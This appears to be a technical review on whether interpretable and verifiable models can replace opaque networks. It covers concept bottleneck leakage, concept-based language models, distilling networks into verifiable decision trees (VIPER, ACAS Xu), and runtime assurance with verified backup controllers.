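Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, measured leakage on the bird dataset in several ways. They first tested how well classifiers could identify a species from only the human concept annotations for each photograph, and the classifiers were right at most 37.5% of the time. A joint concept bottleneck reached 72.6%, and a concept embedding model, which represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of one, reached 76.9%. The annotations are noisy because a single online worker labelled each photograph, so 37.5% is not a strict ceiling, but a gap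 of 35 points is hard to explain by noise alone.

The usual training labels cause part of the problem. Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same 112 labels, decided by majority vote, even if the bird's legs were out of view. Someone who reported only what each photograph shows would agree with these labels about 82% of the time, but the two models agreed about 95% of the time. They can only do this by recognising the species first, at least in part, and outputting what is typical of it.

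Next, Saralajew and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to each model's concept values to see how much of its accuracy these could account for:

| Model | Training labels | Model's own accuracy | Accuracy from its concept values alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | Same for whole species | 72.6% | 69.0% |
| Concept embedding | Same for whole species | 76.9% | 69.7% |
| Concept bottleneck | Separate for each photo | 58.2% | 57.2% |
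| Concept embedding | Separate for each photo | 67.5% | 52.2% |

The concept embedding model loses up to 15 points because its predictions also use the longer lists of numbers, which users don't see. The ordinary bottleneck loses little, but that doesn't rule out leakage, because its concept values carry far more information about the species than the human annotations do.

Rounding the values to yes or no is a common remedy, but with whole-species labels, the accuracy recoverable from the values barely fell, staying between 68% and 70%. Eight yes-or-no answers are enough to give each of 200 species its own code, and these models have 112.

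The researchers also blurred the body part that a concept refers to. In the concept embedding model, this lowered the concept's value by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. A user looking at the concept values would hardly notice that the evidence for the concept had been removed.

Saralajew and colleagues cite an argument by Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga that some leakage may be necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete, because the model would otherwise discard useful evidence. That is a fair defence of the model as a classifier but a weaker defence of the explanation, because the user can't tell which part of a value is about stripes.

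### What it costs to close the leaks

Independent training stops the species labels from shaping the concept values, though on birds it was about four points less accurate than joint training. It can't stop g from recognising the species and filling in typical concepts, however. Saralajew and colleagues therefore also restricted what g could see. In their strictest models, each concept value depended on one small patch of the image, and training used only the concept loss. They then measured how well a simple classifier could identify the species from the concept values:

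| What each concept value can depend on | Correct concepts | Correct species |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| A patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| A patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| A patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

With the largest patches, accuracy falls to roughly what the human annotations support. Some of the loss may come from the different network the researchers had to use to restrict the model's view. Training the 33-pixel model jointly raised species accuracy to 55% but lowered concept accuracy to 70.6%.

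Even the restricted model often used the wrong part of the bird to predict a concept. When trained with concept labels assigned to whole species, it predicted concepts about the body, wings and tail mostly from the head, which is a good clue to the species. Labelling each photograph separately reduced this tendency, but species accuracy was then only 25%.

Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, propose a different remedy. A multimodal model captions the image, a program removes the names of classes and broader groups, and a text classifier predicts the class from the edited caption. They call the design leakage-free by construction because the classifier never sees the image and training it can't alter the captions. They report accuracy competitive with other concept bottlenecks. But the captioning model may still recognise a robin and describe a typical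 robin rather than the one in the image, much as the bird models fill in typical concepts. The classifier is also a transformer instead of a linear layer, so the second half of the model is opaque too.

The usual evidence that interpretable vision models can match opaque ones comes from prototype networks, which Rudin also cites. ProtoPNet, the best known, compares parts of a photograph with parts of training images and adds up the similarities, so its answer can be explained by, for example, a wing that resembles a known wing. Its developers reported accuracy close to that of comparable ordinary networks on birds. However, a deep network computes the features that ProtoPNet compares, and Saralajew and colleagues note that a position in such a network's feature map need not correspond to the same position in the image, so the highlighted wing may not be what produced the match. The accuracy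 results support Rudin's point that people shouldn't assume interpretable models are much less accurate, but they don't show that a person can follow the whole computation.

### Do the concepts help people decide?

A partly wrong explanation could still be useful if it helped people spot the model's mistakes. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested this with 705 participants. Of these, 363 judged whether emails were fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure", and 342 distinguished Savannah sparrows from Le Conte's sparrows.

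Each participant classified ten items under one of four conditions: no help, the model's answer alone, the answer with six concepts, or the answer with six concepts that they could change. The model was right on eight of the ten items. Participants received no feedback on their answers.

| Support | Emails: correct | Birds: correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
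| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and adjustable concepts | 83% | 83% |

On both tasks, people who saw concepts did significantly better than people without help, but not significantly better than people who saw only the model's answer. The concepts did help when the model misclassified an email. In those cases, 68% of answers from people who saw fixed concepts were correct, compared with 55% from people who saw only the model's answer.

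About a third of the people who could change concepts never did so. Excluding them raises accuracy on birds with adjustable concepts to 86%. The difference from the 79% achieved with the model's answer alone is then just statistically significant (p = 0.049). Those who used the feature may have been more motivated, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that motivation fully explains the result, because excluding non-users made no difference on emails. They conclude that these models help most when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to identify, and people engage with them. Active users were slightly less likely to agree that the model could outperform a novice.

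These were binary choices with six concepts. On the full bird task, a user would face 112 concepts and 200 species, and would probably check far fewer of them.

### Named concepts in a language model

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed language models built to be interpretable and found that developers had tested most of them only at small or moderate scale. Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, is a larger attempt, with 8 billion parameters. It fills in masked tokens within blocks of 64 instead of writing strictly from left to right.

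Its developers first needed a list of concepts broad enough for general text. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) divided 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks and had an existing language model tag each one, which produced about 14 million different tags. A program grouped tags with similar meanings, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", discarded incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates. A language model named the remaining groups, giving a final list of 33,732 concepts. A smaller model then labelled about 11 billion chunks of training text with these concepts.

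To test the names, the researchers showed people the words most characteristic of a concept. In 55% of responses, people found a recognisable concept in the words, and in 17% they judged them incoherent. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, people rated the fit of the machine-written names at 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 or less for names taken from similar but wrong concepts. The names are therefore reasonably good, but their assignment to text is less reliable. A language model rated the relevance of the assigned concepts to new chunks of text at 2.94 out of 5 on average.

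### How Steerling splits a score

Before a language model outputs a token, it computes an internal vector h and compares it with a vector W for each token in its vocabulary. The result of each comparison is that token's score. Steerling writes h as a sum of three parts:

h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The first part is a sum of the named concepts' vectors, each weighted by an activation between 0 and 1. The second is the same kind of sum over about 100,000 other concepts that the model learns without labels. In the final version, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute at any position. Comparing h with W is linear, so each token's score splits into the same three parts.

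The split is exact because the remainder is whatever the first two parts leave out. The same would be true of any list of concepts, even a meaningless one, so training has to make the concepts informative. As in the bird models, a concept loss compares the activations with the labels. The labels only say that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, so the loss uses the probability that at least one token expresses it. If three tokens have activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, that probability is

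1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.78.

A second loss trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce what the named ones miss, and a third discourages overlap between the two groups. During training, the developers randomly drop parts of the remainder so that the model relies on it less.

Madsen and colleagues report that the named and unnamed concepts together account for 87.6% of the scores in the base model and 89.3% after instruction tuning. These figures don't show how much comes from the named concepts alone, which are the only ones with labels from the list. The measure also counts the size of each contribution but not its sign. Suppose the named concepts add 5 to a token's score, the unnamed ones subtract 4, and the remainder adds 1. By this measure the concepts account for 90% of the score, but the final score is only 2, and the remainder contributes half of that.

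There is good evidence that the named vectors affect the output. When the researchers added a randomly chosen concept's vector during generation, a language model rated the concept's presence in the text at 1.25 out of 2, though the text was not very fluent, at 1.06 out of 2. In an earlier version, presence was 0.03 without the added vector. Asking that version for the concept in the prompt gave 0.91 for presence and 1.59 for fluency.

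### Does the cost grow with scale?

Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without the concept module, over a roughly thousandfold range of computation. They tested both diffusion models like Steerling and ordinary left-to-right models. Adding the module changed the relationship between computation and loss only slightly, and interpretability measures improved as the models grew. They conclude that interpretability carries a small penalty that stays constant with scale.

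One reason to believe this is that the module's share of the parameters shrinks as the model grows. It is about 89% at the smallest size and 4% in Steerling, and would be less than 1% at the frontier. A curve fitted to the small models also predicted Steerling's loss fairly well, at 2.61 against an actual 2.72.

However, the small models are a weak basis for the conclusion, because the module dominates them and makes their losses unusually high, which exaggerates the benefit of growth. The fitted curves are also uncertain. For diffusion models with concepts, the estimated loss with unlimited parameters and data is 1.94, with a 90% interval from 0.14 to 2.47. Concepts seem unlikely to make frontier models perform much worse, but these experiments can't rule it out.

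Steerling's base model averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, released between 2023 and early 2025, range from 48.2% to 67.3% and average 57.8%. Steerling's average is about 10% lower in relative terms, which is impressive for a constrained model whose peers used 2 to 16 times as much training computation. The gap is wider after instruction tuning, when Steerling averages 33.6% on six benchmarks and five comparable models average 45.4%.

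Steerling is also far from the frontier. Its training took 7.6 × 10²² operations, and Meta used about 500 times as many for Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024. The tuned Steerling solves 49.2% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, and the base model solves 8.5% of the short programming tasks in HumanEval. Frontier models came close to solving both benchmarks long ago. Steerling shows that a model can combine named concepts with useful language ability, but it is not yet an alternative for anyone who needs a frontier model.

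### Transformers with few connections

In 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make transformers readable without choosing any concepts in advance. They kept most of the weights at zero throughout training. In an ordinary transformer, each unit connects to so many others that it takes part in many unrelated computations. A model with few connections has to use them more selectively, and people can trace small circuits that carry out particular tasks.

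People still have to work out what each circuit does, but they can follow actual connections instead of relying on a label. Weight-sparse transformers are again less capable than ordinary ones, and they run inefficiently on current hardware and are difficult to scale. The OpenAI researchers also trained sparse and ordinary models together, with linear maps between their internal vectors, so that features found in the sparse model could help explain the ordinary one. These explanations depend on the accuracy of the maps. Fewer connections might also make a network easier to verify, though they would not provide the missing specifications for text.

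### What can be proved

If the second part of a bottleneck is linear, proofs about it are easy. In the sparrow example, suppose someone wants to prove that the model answers "Savannah" whenever "striped chest" is at least 0.9 and "warm-coloured chest" is at most 0.1, whatever the eyebrow. The worst case is

3 × 0.9 − 2 × 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.5.

The total is always positive, so the property holds. Each concept occurs only once in the sum, so this bound is exact and the verifier never has to split the problem into cases. For the bird model of Koh and colleagues, proving that one species beats all the others over a range of concept values takes 199 such sums of 112 terms each, which a computer can do almost instantly. Their X-ray model has a small network in place of the linear layer, but that network has only ten inputs, so existing verifiers could probably handle it too.

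The concepts also make specifications easier to write. A hospital could require that more severe bone spurs never lower the arthritis grade, just as a bank can require that more debt never lowers the estimated risk.

But all these proofs start from the concept values, and an opaque network computes those values from the pixels. To extend the sparrow proof to photographs, someone would have to prove that g outputs at least 0.9 for every photograph of a striped chest. Like "shows a pedestrian", "shows a striped chest" has no definition in pixels. Within the size limits that apply to any image network, a verifier could prove that small pixel changes don't alter the concept values much, but it couldn't prove that the values were right.

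Leakage widens this gap. If the value labelled "striped chest" mostly reflects the shape of the head, the sparrow proof is still valid, but it is mostly about head shape. In a concept embedding model, the answer depends on hidden numbers as well as the visible values, so a proof has to cover both.

Steerling's linear output step permits similar proofs. If a developer deletes one named concept's contribution and leaves everything else unchanged, simple arithmetic gives the exact change in every token's score. This does not prove that the model can no longer write about the topic, because related named concepts, unnamed concepts and the remainder may carry the same information. The proof also covers only one prediction, and the transformer that computes h for the next one remains opaque. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable.

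Even without a proof about the concept detector, a person can check the concepts it detects for each input. Bogani and colleagues measured how often people change the concept values when they are able to. In the bird task, participants changed 33% of the wrong values and 5% of the right ones, even though the researchers had chosen photographs in which every concept was clearly visible. In the email task, they changed 22% of the wrong values and 9% of the right ones.

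## Can a verified tree replace the network it was distilled from?

A concept bottleneck still relies on an opaque network to process the input. Distillation aims to remove the network altogether. Developers train an accurate network, record its answers on many inputs, and fit a simpler model, usually a decision tree or a tree ensemble, to those answers. They then measure fidelity, the share of inputs on which the copy gives the same answer as the network. If the copy is faithful enough, they have a model that tree verifiers can check and that keeps much of the network's accuracy.

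### Deploying the tree or explaining the network

A proof about the tree covers the deployed system if the developer replaces the network with the tree. The tree then doesn't have to agree with the network, as long as it does the task well. If the developer instead keeps the network and shows people the tree as an explanation, the proof doesn't cover the model that makes the decisions.

Even when fidelity is high, a proof about the tree may not hold for the network. At 99% fidelity, the two models disagree on 10,000 of every million cases, and these may be the dangerous ones. Suppose 2,000 of the million cases are emergencies, and the tree handles all of them correctly while the network handles none correctly. If the models agree on every other case, fidelity is still 99.8%. A proof that the tree never fails in an emergency would be valid, even though the network fails in every one.

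In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) tried to extend proofs about decision trees to the networks they were distilled from. The networks steer five simulated drones that exchange messages while looking for three targets on a grid. The trees had a fidelity of 97.9%, and a verifier calculated that their probability of a collision during a 200-step mission was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%.

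A tree and its network behave identically until they first disagree, so the network's collision probability is at most the tree's plus the probability that they ever disagree. If they have a 2.1% chance of disagreeing at each of 200 steps, the probability that they ever disagree is at most 200 × 2.1% = 420%, which gives no useful limit because it exceeds 100%. To keep the upper limit on the network's collision probability below 1%, fidelity would have to be at least 99.9965%.

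Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that this bound is useless in practice, so they simulated 10,000 missions with the original networks and found collisions in 0.2% of them. This low rate is reassuring, but they could have run the same simulation without distilling the networks.

Even the figure for the trees is an estimate. The verifier examines two drones at a time and models the others using data from 1,000 simulated runs. The paper calculates that errors in this model could raise the collision probability by up to 1.68 percentage points with seven drones, yet concludes that the probability would stay below 1%. The estimate for seven drones is 0.41%, so the total could reach about 2.1%.

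### How VIPER trains a tree

VIPER, the best-known method for distilling a network into a verifiable tree, dates from 2018. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, designed it for policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each state of a game or a machine. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, using rewards. Trees are hard to train this way, so VIPER trains a network first and uses it as a teacher:

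1. The network plays several games, and VIPER records each state and the action that the network chose.
2. VIPER fits a decision tree to these records.
3. The tree plays. Its mistakes lead to states that the network would rarely reach, and the network supplies the action it would take in each of them.
4. VIPER adds the new records to the old ones and fits a new tree.
5. After repeating steps 3 and 4 many times, VIPER keeps the tree that did best in validation.

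Step 3 matters because a tree that has only seen the network's games has few examples of how to recover from a mistake. An earlier algorithm, DAGGER, already worked this way. VIPER also gives more weight to states where a wrong action is costly. The weight of a state s is

w(s) = V(s) − the lowest Q(s, a) of any action a,

where Q(s, a) is the total reward that the network expects after taking action a, and V(s) is the total it expects after its own choice.

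In the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, if the best push always leads to an expected reward of 200, the wrong push while the pole is upright might lower this to 198, so VIPER gives that state a weight of 2. When the pole is tipping over, the wrong push might lower the reward to 20, so the weight is 180. VIPER then samples the tipping state 90 times as often as the upright one when it fits the tree. The tree can be small because it doesn't use branches to copy choices that barely affect the reward.

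| Task | Network's reward | Tree's reward | Nodes in the tree | What the researchers proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 200 | 200 | 3 | The pole stays up for ten steps |
| Simplified Pong | 250 | 250 | 31 | The tree never loses, after a repair |
| Atari Pong | 21 | 21 | 769 | Size of the safe distance at five states |
| Half-cheetah (a running robot) | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 | Nothing |

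On Atari Pong, DAGGER needed a tree with 7,967 nodes to match VIPER's perfect score. But VIPER's trees aren't the smallest possible. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that other methods can find better trade-offs between size and performance.

The proof for simplified Pong covers a whole game. If the ball starts in the top half of the screen and moves vertically at or above a minimum speed, it must return to the top half within 40 steps. The same argument then applies again, so the tree never misses the ball. The original tree had played perfectly in 50 test games, but the verifier found a counterexample in which the ball starts near the edge and the paddle oscillates and misses. Adding one node at the top of the tree fixed this, as did making the paddle slightly longer. In both cases the verifier then proved the property in under five seconds.

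The original network did not have this flaw, and Bastani and colleagues say they cannot know whether it has others. Neither the tree's failure nor the later proof is therefore evidence about the network's correctness. But the proof does give anyone who deploys the repaired tree a guarantee about that game.

The tree was also faster to verify. Computing the safe distance for the Atari tree took just under 2.9 seconds per state. For a network playing the same game, Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of five states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. The comparison depends on the tools as well as the models, and verifiers for networks have improved greatly since then.

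### A tree for handwritten digits

*Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (Frosst and Hinton, 2017) applies distillation to images of handwritten digits. Each node of a soft decision tree computes a weighted sum of all the pixels and converts it into a probability of taking the right branch. Each leaf holds fixed probabilities for the ten digits, and the model uses the leaf it is most likely to reach. A person can inspect the pattern of weights at each node along the path to that leaf. One such pattern separates 3s from 8s by checking for the strokes that would close the loops.

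| Model | Accuracy on handwritten digits |
|---|---|
| Soft tree trained on the true labels | 94.45% |
| Soft tree distilled from the network | 96.76% |
| Convolutional network | 99.21% |

Distillation closed about half of the accuracy gap between the tree and the network, but the tree still made four times as many errors. On another dataset, which describes printed letters with simple numerical attributes, distillation raised the tree's accuracy from 78.0% to 81.0%, while the networks it was distilled from reached 95.9%.

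The soft tree is also harder to verify than an ordinary decision tree, because each node computes a weighted sum of all the pixels and the leaves do not correspond to box-shaped regions of the input. Frosst and Hinton wanted a model that people could explain and were not aiming for proofs.

### Newer attempts

After seven more years of work, single trees are still not a general substitute for networks. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, distilled existing expert networks into about 40,000 small policies. These almost always matched the experts on simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. On simulated robots and Atari games, they did worse than the experts on average, even though the Atari policies received the positions of objects instead of pixels.

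Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, allowed each tree up to 1,024 leaves. These are some of their average rewards:

| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 500 | 488 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| Lunar lander | 149 | 233 |
| Half-cheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker | 3,917 | 1,815 |

On the lunar lander, the tree beat its teacher, perhaps because the network overfitted. On the half-cheetah, the tree earned 56% of the network's reward, whereas VIPER's tree earned 96% of its own teacher's. But VIPER's teacher was much weaker, and its tree had almost five times as many leaves. Ringer and Tokic suspect the limit on leaves caused the drop in reward. Their training method may also have contributed, since they describe fitting the tree only to states the network generated. Kohler and colleagues found that this works less well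 than having the teacher correct the student as it plays.

Larger trees might recover some of the reward, but they would be harder to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that one can always list the rules that led a deep VIPER tree to an action, but people cannot work through such a tree themselves. This doesn't matter for verification, because a program checks the tree.

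### Aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, allows a closer comparison because researchers have checked networks and tree ensembles against the same ten properties. The system was originally a table of scores for five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The advice depends on seven quantities, namely the distance and angle to the other aircraft, its heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advice.

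Even a reduced version of the table has 120 million grid points and takes up over 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, therefore looked for a smaller model that imitates it. Single decision trees of up to 100 megabytes gave different advice from the table in over 6% of states, while a 2.4-megabyte neural network did so in 2.02%.

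Fidelity was a poor measure of safety here too. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network led to about 127 near mid-air collisions per million, compared with 155 for the table it imitated. Julian and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the way the network interpolates smoothly between grid points, while the table uses the nearest point.

The network was 50 times slower than the table, so 45 small networks replaced it, one for each combination of previous advice and time until loss of vertical separation. Each small network takes the remaining five inputs. Compressing the table into networks saved memory but made verification hard. The table gives the same scores throughout the region around each grid point, so a computer could probably have checked the ten properties by going through the entries.

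In *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles*, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2021) then distilled the networks into boosted ensembles of 200 trees each, because the table itself was not public. The ensembles agreed with the networks on more than 95% of held-out samples. The researchers checked the ensembles with VoTE, which enumerates possible combinations of leaves. The network results below come from *Reluplex*, and the times are averages per model.

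| Property | Networks (2017) | Time | Tree ensembles (2021) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 proved, 4 timeouts | 2.7 hours | 45 proved | about 1 s |
| 2 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 38 minutes | 36 proved, 4 violated | about 1 s |
| 3 | 42 proved | 11 minutes | 42 proved | about 1 s |
| 4 | 42 proved | 5 minutes | 42 proved | about 1 s |
| 5 | proved | 5.4 hours | proved | about 1 s |
| 6 | proved | 50 hours | violated | about 1 s |
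| 7 | timeout | – | violated | about 30 s |
| 8 | violated | 11 hours | proved | about 10 minutes |
| 9 | proved | 28 hours | violated | about 1 s |
| 10 | proved | 5.5 hours | proved | about 1 s |

Properties 3 and 4 forbid "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead. Property 5 requires a strong right turn when it is near and approaching from the left. Property 2, which says that "clear of conflict" is never the worst option for a distant and much slower aircraft, turned out to be stricter than necessary, and the network researchers accepted the violations. (The two papers also count different numbers of models for this property.)

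The ensembles were much faster to check but no safer by these tests. They violated properties 6 and 9, which the networks provably satisfy, even though Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani had replaced every training example that broke a property. The ensemble did satisfy property 8, which the network violated. Evidently, a property proved for one model can't be assumed to hold for the other, even when one learned from the other and they agree on 95% of cases.

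The speed advantage has also shrunk, since the best network verifiers can now prove or disprove each ACAS Xu specification in under two minutes. A developer who can wait that long has little reason to accept a tree that changes up to 5% of the advice just to get an answer in one second. Verification is therefore no longer a clear reason to choose a tree for this system.

The specification premise is only partly true. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani call the ten properties sanity checks and say there are too few of them for a complete safety argument. Each property applies to a single piece of advice, but a collision results from a sequence of them.

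### Proofs about sequences of decisions

*Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to check whether any sequence of a policy's decisions can lead from a permitted starting state to an unsafe one. There may be infinitely many states, so the verifier sorts them into a finite number of groups using conditions such as "the wall is less than one step away". For every two groups, it uses Veritas to check whether the policy can move from some state in the first to some state in the second. If so, it draws an arrow from the first group to the second.

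If no path of arrows leads from a starting group to an unsafe one, the policy is safe. A path to an unsafe group may be a false alarm, because the arrow into a group may end at a different state from the one where the arrow out of it begins. The verifier then adds a condition that splits the group and checks again.

The tasks included stacking blocks, transporting packages, steering a small robot past obstacles and a logistics problem from Airbus. In the Airbus task, aircraft parts arrive in one order and the factory needs them in another. A state is unsafe if every storage rack is full. The ensembles had 5 to 30 trees, and their fidelity was close to 100% in almost all cases, though good policies for the Airbus task were sometimes hard to learn. Jain and colleagues could usually verify the ensembles faster than the networks, often by orders of magnitude. They proved some ensembles safe within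 seconds, while verifying the networks they were distilled from timed out after 12 hours.

This is better evidence for trees than ACAS Xu provides, because the trees do the task about as well as the networks and the proofs cover whole runs. Part of the gap may still come from the tools, since the network proofs used Marabou and a faster network verifier might narrow it.

One robot experiment also shows why proofs about the distilled ensembles don't apply to the original network. The researchers distilled a network that sometimes drives into a wall, and the resulting ensembles were provably safe. At the last step, the ensembles turn, while the network moves forward. Jain and colleagues call this difference a coincidence, since nothing in the training rewarded the ensembles for behaving differently. A robot that still used the network would sometimes hit a wall, despite the proof for the ensembles.

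### Why the inputs have to be few and meaningful

These successes involve a handful of quantities, such as positions, speeds and distances, partly because a tree can need far more leaves as inputs are added. Suppose the right action depends on whether the sum of the inputs exceeds some limit, with each input between 0 and 1. A single network unit can represent that slanted boundary exactly, but an ordinary tree has to approximate it with a staircase of boxes, one per leaf. To get within about a tenth of the boundary, it needs roughly 10 boxes for two inputs, 10,000 for five and a billion for ten. An ensemble that adds up many coarse trees needs far fewer leaves, but it is harder to verify.

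Good features can simplify the boundaries. In the drone study, trees given the 14 raw observations reached 78.2% fidelity. Farooq and Iqbal raised this to 97.9% by designing 50 features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of drones within range. People can design such features when they know which quantities matter, but for photographs they don't. A teacher network doesn't help much there, because it improves the labels on the training examples, but the inputs are still pixels.

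VIPER's experiment on the Atari game Pong avoided the problem by giving the tree simpler input than the teacher network had. The teacher played from images, but the tree received seven numbers describing the ball and the paddle, which a separate program had extracted. The proofs about the tree assume that these numbers are correct. Extracting them correctly is easy in Pong, but the equivalent program in a car would have to detect pedestrians, which is much harder.

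Better algorithms can make a good tree faster to find, but they can't produce a small tree for a task that has none. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024), for example, gives a method that runs in polynomial time by using the network's internal values. It assumes that these values encode the tree's intermediate steps in a simple linear way.

### From trees to programs

If trees are too rigid, developers can distill the network into a short program. Kohler and colleagues distilled networks into four kinds of model: linear formulas, small neural networks, ordinary trees, and trees whose nodes test weighted sums. They wrote each one out as plain code, one operation at a time, to compare the programs' length and speed. For a car that has to climb out of a valley, the linear policy computes three weighted sums of position and speed and picks the action with the largest sum.

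Among the programs, small networks tended to earn the most reward on simple control tasks, and trees did best on the Atari games. Weighted sums remove the staircase problem but make verification harder, as they do in the soft tree. Writing a small network as code doesn't make it easier to verify. A program with unrestricted loops could express far more, but no algorithm can decide for every such program whether it meets its specification.

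## Can a system be safe if only some of its components are verified?

Distillation fails when no small tree or program can do the network's task. Developers may still be able to verify some parts of the system. In one approach, the network controls the system, but a small verified program can override its decisions. In another, the network writes software with machine-checked proofs, and developers deploy that software instead of the network.

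### A verified backup for an unverified driver

In runtime assurance, a monitor checks a controller while it runs and switches to a safer backup when danger is close. The best-known form is the Simplex architecture. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the monitored controller is complex and may be a neural network or even a human pilot. Engineers verify the backup and the monitor but not the complex controller.

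Suppose a neural network drives a shuttle bus, and all the backup can do is brake as hard as possible. The bus is travelling at 10 metres per second and can slow down by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. The monitor checks the situation ten times a second. Until the next check, the worst the network can do is accelerate at the bus's limit, say 2 metres per second every second. The bus would then cover 1.01 metres, reach 10.2 metres per second, and need another 10.4 metres to stop. So the monitor must switch to the backup if the nearest obstacle ahead is less than about 11.4 metres away. In general, for speed v, maximum acceleration a, braking rate b and time T between checks, it switches if the distance is less than

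vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b).

This rule is enough to prove that the bus never hits a stationary obstacle, provided it starts far enough away to stop. If the monitor leaves the network in control, the bus will still be able to stop at the next check, whatever the network does in between. If the monitor switches control away from the network, the bus can stop now, because the monitor confirmed this at the previous check. The proof assumes nothing about how the network makes decisions, so it holds however large or opaque the network is.

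Simplex therefore doesn't need the accuracy premise. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the backup controller needs to keep the system safe, not match the advanced controller's abilities. However, the backup sometimes intervenes when the network would have coped. In the traditional design it then stays in control for good, so one false alarm stops the system from finishing its task. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lets the network take over again, and retrains it while the system runs so that it behaves more safely. The paper's case studies include a rover crossing a field of obstacles and an artificial pancreas.

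Braking is an easy backup to verify because a stationary bus is usually safe. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a backup that keeps several aircraft apart may be too complicated to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that checks the backup during operation instead. Before the system carries out a command, the monitor checks that a safe backup manoeuvre could follow it. If not, the system falls back on the last manoeuvre that passed. Mehmood and colleagues proved that this design is safe and applied it to groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks, where it prevented collisions even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

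Engineers already use runtime assurance in flight control and spacecraft, according to *GURU* (2026). These systems have exact equations of motion, and their sensors measure most of the quantities in those equations directly.

### How wrong may perception be?

The proof about the bus assumes that the monitor receives the true distance and that the brakes work as expected. On ice, the bus might slow down by only 2 metres per second every second, and the monitor would have to switch at 27 metres instead of 11.4. Engineers can measure the grip of tyres on ice and allow for it. The distance is a bigger problem if a camera and a second neural network estimate it, because the safety of the bus again depends on an opaque model.

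A perception contract limits how wrong that second network may be. For example, it might require that the reported distance never exceed the true distance by more than 2 metres in daylight. The monitor can then add 2 metres to its threshold and switch at 13.4 metres. The proof is valid again whenever the contract holds.

Engineers can also derive the contract from the task. If the bus has to pass within 15 metres of parked vehicles at this speed without braking, the margin can be at most 3.6 metres, and a perception system with larger errors is not good enough. A contract for a taxiing aircraft would similarly limit the errors in its estimated heading and distance from the centre line. Such limits are much more useful requirements than local robustness, because they concern the quantities that determine whether the vehicle is safe.

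Someone still has to check that the network meets the contract. Nobody can define in pixels every image a camera could take at a given distance, so researchers can prove the contract only for images that a generator produces.

They can also search for violations in a simulator. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested an experimental Boeing system in which a neural network tracks the centre line of a runway. They described runway scenarios in a programming language, ran them in a flight simulator, and used the failures to retrain the network. This eliminated several kinds of failure, but such a search can't show that none are left.

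Statistical testing gives a weaker guarantee than a proof. If engineers compare estimated and true distances in n independent scenes and find no violation, they can be 95% confident that violations occur in less than about 3/n of such scenes. With 30,000 scenes, that limit is one in 10,000. But the bus checks its distance ten times a second, so a violation could still occur every 17 minutes on average. Most violations would be harmless because no obstacle is near, but they may be more likely when there is an unusual obstacle, which is harder to recognise. To show with the same confidence that violations occur less than once in 1,000 hours, engineers would need about 108 million independent scenes without a violation. Even then, the result would apply only to the conditions in which they collected the scenes.

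A second sensor can catch some violations while the bus is driving, because the monitor can brake if the camera and the radar disagree. This works poorly if both readings go wrong for the same reason. *GURU* cites operating experience from nuclear power, where the main concern about digital control systems is a software fault that every identical copy shares. The established defence is to use components of different designs, so a second copy of the same vision network would add little.

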